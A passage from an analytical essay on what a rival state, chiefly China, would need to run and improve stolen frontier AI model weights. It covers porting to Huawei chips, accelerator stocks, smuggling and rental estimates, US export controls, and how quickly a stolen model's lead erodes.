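A thief's accelerators may come from a different maker than the model owner's. The weights are numbers and can move to any chip, but the software that processes them is harder to move. Its most important parts are kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Programmers write kernels to suit a particular chip's memory and circuits, so one written for Nvidia chips will not run efficiently, or at all, on Huawei's Ascend.

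DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has moved its models between the two. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released support for Huawei's Ascend chips in six packages of basic software, including kernels and a language for writing them. They argue that neither company could have done this alone, because Huawei had no leading AI laboratory to test its chips and DeepSeek could not buy all the computing power it needed. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

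Two months later, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the public traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Over two hours, they produced about 138 tokens a second for each request, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). That is roughly 100 English words a second, easily fast enough for practical use. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, but the median wait for the first token was only 277 milliseconds, in large part because of caching. The system had already processed 97.2 per cent of the input and could reuse the results, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report.

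Unlike a thief, DeepSeek's engineers designed the model themselves and could choose features that suited Huawei's chips. A stolen American model may contain operations for which nobody has written an Ascend kernel. The two dates also can't be used to measure how long the move took, because the work began before September. But DeepSeek needed an efficient system that could serve paying customers, while a thief with one important task could accept slow, general-purpose kernels and improve them later. The new packages should also shorten the work for the next model, and DeepSeek has published much of its code for anyone to use.

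Memory is not a serious obstacle either. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel tested has 128 GiB, or 137 GB, almost as much as an H200. Eight of them would hold the trillion-parameter example at 8 bits with about 100 GB to spare. Number formats could cause some trouble, because a chip that doesn't support a model's 4-bit format has to convert the weights to another format, which may take more memory. Moonshot AI says it chose K3's format for "broad hardware compatibility". A closed developer that uses only its own data centres has less reason to choose a widely compatible format.

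A Chinese state agency that could get help from Huawei and DeepSeek would therefore probably need weeks or months to move a stolen model. A state without such companies would find it easier to obtain a few Nvidia servers than to move the model.

### A few copies, a mass service or a research programme

A thief with a narrow task might need only one to a few dozen servers. An intelligence agency, for example, might use the model to search a rival's software for weaknesses or to read intercepted documents. The first stage of distillation, in which the stolen model generates text for training another model, could also run on this much hardware. At 5,000 tokens a second, one server would produce a billion tokens in just over two days, so it could match the "billions of tokens" in the American allegations within weeks. Training the other model on that text would take far more hardware.

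A service for millions of people needs much more hardware. According to a headline on 第一财经's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), the DeepSeek product DeepSeek Harness had 1.54 million daily users in November 2026 and processed 92 trillion tokens a day. That is about a billion tokens a second, or 60 million a day for each user. 凤凰网 reports that a fully loaded Ascend accelerator can read 929,600 tokens a second with caching. If all the traffic had been cached input to V4.1 Flash, reading it would have taken about 1,150 accelerators running around the clock, or about 41,000 without caching. The real service also needs capacity to write answers and handle busy hours, and a larger model would need more accelerators for the same traffic.

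Even a modest service works better with more than the minimum hardware. Northflank, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot AI recommended at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, eight times as many as AMD used, a number that can divide the model's experts more efficiently. The recommendation is for commercial operators, and a thief running one copy doesn't need to follow it.

AI research uses the most hardware, though running the AI agents that do the research may not take much of it. If each agent works at 50 tokens a second, a server producing 5,000 tokens a second can run 100 agents, so 10,000 agents would need 100 servers. The agents' experiments would also need accelerators. Repeating Kimi K2's training once would occupy 1,000 servers, or 8,000 accelerators, for about twelve days. A laboratory that wanted to test many ideas at that scale would need tens of thousands of accelerators, however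 capable the stolen model was.

### How soon a stolen model is overtaken

The owner of a stolen model usually overtakes the thief by releasing a better one. According to the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Claude Fable 5. A thief who stole Fable 5 on its release day would have had the best Fable model for less than three months.

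A stolen model's advantage over what the thief could download for free also disappears soon, as open-weight models catch up. Raschka compared each open-weight model's release date with the date a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights in November 2026, Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

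Such scores may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro on one widely used index. But Kimi came thirteenth in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, according to 问舟.

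A rough formula for a thief's useful lead over open models is:

useful lead = gap to open models + time stolen before release − time needed to get the model running

If the gap is four months and the model is stolen on its release day, two months of setup would use up half the lead. If the thief took the model three months before release, five months of lead would remain after setup. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score earlier with private models, so an unreleased model is worth more to a thief than a public one. By the same formula, a delay that would hardly matter for an atomic bomb could remove most of the benefit of stealing weights.

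A stolen model still works after open models overtake it, and those open models may lack the ability a thief wants. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot AI deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing working cyberattacks before releasing it. A stolen model that still had this skill could stay useful to hackers even after open models had passed it on general tests. Its value would fall as defenders used newer models to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

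### Why improving it is harder

The thief could try to keep up by training the stolen model further. This takes much more memory than running it, because the computer has to store how each weight is changing as well as the weight itself. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for a trillion parameters. That would take 114 H200s instead of the eight needed to run the model. Some methods use less memory by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They can adapt the model to a new subject but are less likely to produce the next frontier model.

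Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3, so it began where a thief would, with a finished set of weights. Maier reports that the company then used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The training covered hundreds of kinds of task, and the company had to rework its training software to get steady gains. A thief trying to improve a stolen model this way would need similar tasks, software and staff, which the weights don't include.

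The Interconnects newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open models by training directly on users' feedback. A thief who runs a stolen model in secret has few users to learn from. Offering it to the public would require the hardware for a mass service and risk exposing the theft.

Another leading AI company is the thief best able to improve stolen weights, because it already has the staff, training software and accelerators. It could study the design, use the model to produce training data and apply what it learned to its own next model. Glitz and Meyersson found a similar pattern in East Germany, where stolen information helped most in industries already close to the West. But such a company would gain the least from just running the stolen model, since its own would be only a few months behind.

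## 2022 to 2026: how many accelerators a rival state has to run stolen weights

American accelerator controls mainly target China, which already has enough chips to run thousands of copies of a stolen model. In early 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that Chinese companies had access to computing power equal to that of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 accelerators. That was about an eighth of the computing power of all the AI chips that the leading designers had sold. More than a third of the Chinese companies' computing power came from chips they rented abroad.

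Analysts usually count accelerators in H100-equivalents because chips differ so much. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the same figure for the H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100. The unit suits training better than inference, which often depends more on memory.

### The controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped sales to China of accelerators that exceeded limits on arithmetic speed and on the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but had slower links. The department banned these too a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory for its class.

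| Date | Change | What Nvidia could still sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and links | A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | Much stricter limits on arithmetic | H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Very little |
| July 2025 | United States allows the H20 again | H20, until China restricted imports |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | H200, to approved customers |
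| November 2026 | Licences for many foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | H200 in principle, but Nvidia had stopped shipping it |

The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but in July an American official told Congress that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

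By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was restricting imports to make the country less dependent on American technology, even though its companies were short of computing power. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

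The United States also briefly planned to control the weights themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export certain models' weights and created a worldwide licensing system for accelerators. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the category for weights. Removing that category makes little difference to theft, because thieves would ignore a licence requirement.

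### China's stock by source

ChinaTalk built its estimate from company reports, sales data and simulations of the less visible trade.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
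| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Chinese companies bought about 86 per cent of the legal total after the controls began, as chips that Nvidia and AMD were still allowed to sell. The H20 was by far the most common, with about 1.5 million sold. These add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to the table because the H20 does arithmetic slowly, but according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 for inference. The table therefore understates how useful China's legally bought chips would be to a thief who only wants to run a model.

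The table leaves out the H200. According to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 of these chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. If so, they have more computing power than all of China's earlier legal purchases combined, and the Chinese government could release them at any time. But that number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion, about six times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter when most must have been delivered. Many of the chips may belong to intermediaries in other countries, or the figure may be too high.

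Huawei's chips account for over three-quarters of the Chinese computing power in the table. The rest comes from at least nine other companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, most of whose chips are much slower.

In a second article with the same title, ChinaTalk estimated demand, the number of chips China needed to train and run its models, and again arrived at 2.8 million. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the calculation gave a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents and reached 2.8 million only by assuming that the fleet was 20 per cent utilised. At 40 per cent, the result would have been 1.4 million.

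According to a Chinese government speech that a reader cited below the first article, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). If these are 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power inside the country. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

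Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers in China sold banned chips and how many chips each sold, which gave a median of 700,000. The medians are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators miss. Epoch AI's best guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, though it considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible.

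Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. In the first, American prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, over $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware that went to a front company. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China but implies that most of the rest went there too. The second case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators, although Nvidia's records placed only about 86,000 at its sites. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Megaspeed also had a legal business renting chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. If the missing chips turned up in Malaysia, Epoch AI would have to lower its estimate considerably.

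Tracing individual shipments has uncovered far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5 per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case.

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 10 to 15 kilowatts per eight-accelerator server, that would be 100,000 to 150,000 servers, or about a million accelerators. Chips that arrived in 2026 may account for part of the difference from Epoch AI's figure.

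Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went first. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. Legal goods can create the same mismatch, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers.

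Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's repair service. This is a serious handicap for a company that links thousands of them to train a model, but it matters less to a thief who runs separate copies of a stolen model on separate servers, because one broken server doesn't stop the others.

### Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent accelerators that it could not legally buy, including Nvidia's newest. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many were rented this way. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025. She subtracted chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, sales to China, and the computing power that American AI laboratories use. That left about 9 million, the most that Chinese companies could have rented. Reported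 contracts add up to about 670,000, and she thinks the true number is probably near that.

The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026), the bureau that administers export controls, says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments. Chip exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for most accelerator exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

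"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers. The rule could badly hurt a Chinese company that trains models in Malaysia, but a customer that needs only a few dozen servers can stay below the threshold.

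The rule disrupted the trade immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They add that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

Running stolen weights on rented machines is risky. The state would have to load them onto a server that someone else owns, where the operator might copy or report them, and a government could cut off access overnight. It would be safer to move ordinary work to rented machines abroad and run the stolen model on the domestic chips this frees. But if access to rented machines were then cut, the state would have to choose between running the stolen model and its companies' other work.

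### Memory for Huawei's accelerators

Huawei's output depends less on its designers than on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and has worked out where their memory will come from:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
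| Ascend 910C | High-bandwidth memory stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of these chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026, so CXMT and a smaller Chinese supplier will have to expand quickly just to replace it. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

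The 1.5 million accelerators are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, even though in September it announced a faster schedule for its next chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

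The shortage limits how many copies China can run and how fast each one runs, but it doesn't prevent a thief from running a stolen model. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use no high-bandwidth memory. Eight Ascend 950PRs can together read 12,800 GB a second. A trillion-parameter model that uses 32 GB of weights for each token could therefore generate at most 400 tokens a second for one user. That is a fifth of the limit for AMD's server, but several times faster than anyone can read.

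### From accelerators to copies

If one copy needs a server with eight accelerators, 100,000 accelerators can run 12,500 copies. Huawei has a site of about this size at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on each roof to work out how much power the computers could use, then inferred from Huawei's sales figures which chips were probably inside. They concluded that 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were running there.

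| Stock | Accelerators | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 113,000 | 14,000 |
| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 75,000 |
| H20s sold legally | 1.5 million | 187,000 |
| Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs sold by March 2026 | 1.5 million | 188,000 |

Some of these servers would need a compressed model. Eight H20s, with 96 GB of memory each, can hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits each but not at 8. The same is true of eight Ascend 910Bs, although at 4 bits they would have almost no memory left for the text the model is processing. A model with several trillion parameters would need two or more servers per copy, so the same servers could run at most half as many copies.

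Most of these chips are also in use for other work, so the state would have to take them from companies that need them. It would not have to take many, because 100,000 Ascend 910Cs provide about 76,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China.

American companies have far more computing power. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest for AI. Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, so the share could be between 3 and 12 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had then.

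If each H100 server can run 100 AI agents at once, and other chips can run agents in proportion to their computing power, the 100,000 Ascends could run about 950,000 agents and Colossus 2 about 14 million. Agents on either fleet could search a rival's software for weaknesses. But in a race to develop the next model, the side with Colossus 2 could run about 15 times as many agents and experiments, even if both sides began with identical weights.

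### How far accelerators resemble uranium

The case for treating accelerators like uranium is that both are physical goods a thief can't copy. Accelerators come from a handful of factories, and a large collection of them needs so much power and cooling that satellites can find it. Officials could in principle estimate how many chips a rival has and limit what it can do with a stolen model. Groves hoped to limit the Soviet bomb programme in a similar way when he tried to buy up the world's uranium.

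The comparison between fissile material and accelerators is weakest for the first copy of a stolen model. A state can't build a bomb without a minimum quantity of fissile material. Running one copy of a model takes only a server or two, and China has hundreds of thousands of servers. It would keep them even under a complete ban on sales from 2027.

Running a model does not use up the chips either. If 5 per cent of China's accelerators failed each year and none were replaced, 77 per cent would still work after five years. They would gradually fall behind newer chips, but they would lose value to a thief mainly because later models might be too large to run on them.

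Accelerators are also harder to police than uranium because they have many ordinary uses. Few people outside the nuclear industry need tons of uranium, but banks, universities and video companies all use accelerators. An inspector who found 10,000 of them in a data centre could not tell from the hardware whether they were running a stolen model or recommending videos. Companies can also rent accelerators to users on another continent without shipping the chips. Estimates of smuggling and renting all have wide ranges, which suggests that nobody has a reliable count.

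Better software lets a fixed stock of accelerators do more work. Caching, for example, spares DeepSeek's accelerators most of the work of processing their input. Not every task allows such a large saving, but an intelligence agency with a fixed amount of text to process would need fewer chips each year, even under a perfect embargo.

These objections are weaker when the thief is competing with the model's owner. Better software helps both sides, but the owner can run it on more and newer chips. China's old chips keep working, but Nvidia will ship about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Chip controls that can't stop China from running a few thousand copies of a model may still keep it from running as many as an American company does. The uranium comparison is therefore more convincing for the size of an arsenal than for the date of the first bomb.

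### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a theft of this kind. In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, from smuggled, older and domestic chips. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of the best American model, and China's leading laboratory starts using them. The theft closes much of the gap, but the American laboratory has more chips and soon trains a better model. Later that year the Chinese laboratory is still about two months behind. In one of the two endings, the American government gives the leading American laboratory most of its domestic rivals' chips, raising that laboratory's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

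The guess of 12 per cent was close to ChinaTalk's estimate, which works out at 14 per cent of the chips sold by the leading designers, or 9 per cent without rented chips. The rest of the story is a judgement about how much faster AI research goes with more chips, so it isn't evidence that a thief with fewer chips would stay two months behind, or behind at all.

### Distillation

A rival can also get some of a model's abilities through distillation, as six Chinese companies did, according to the joint American advisory of September 2026. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and the owner can slow the process by blocking suspicious accounts. But the copier can design its own model for Huawei's chips and avoid having to move an unfamiliar American model onto them.

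Distillation takes more hardware than running one stolen copy, because it involves training a model. The 8,000 accelerators in the Kimi K2 example would be enough, and a company that starts from an existing open model would need fewer. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, according to AsiaOne.
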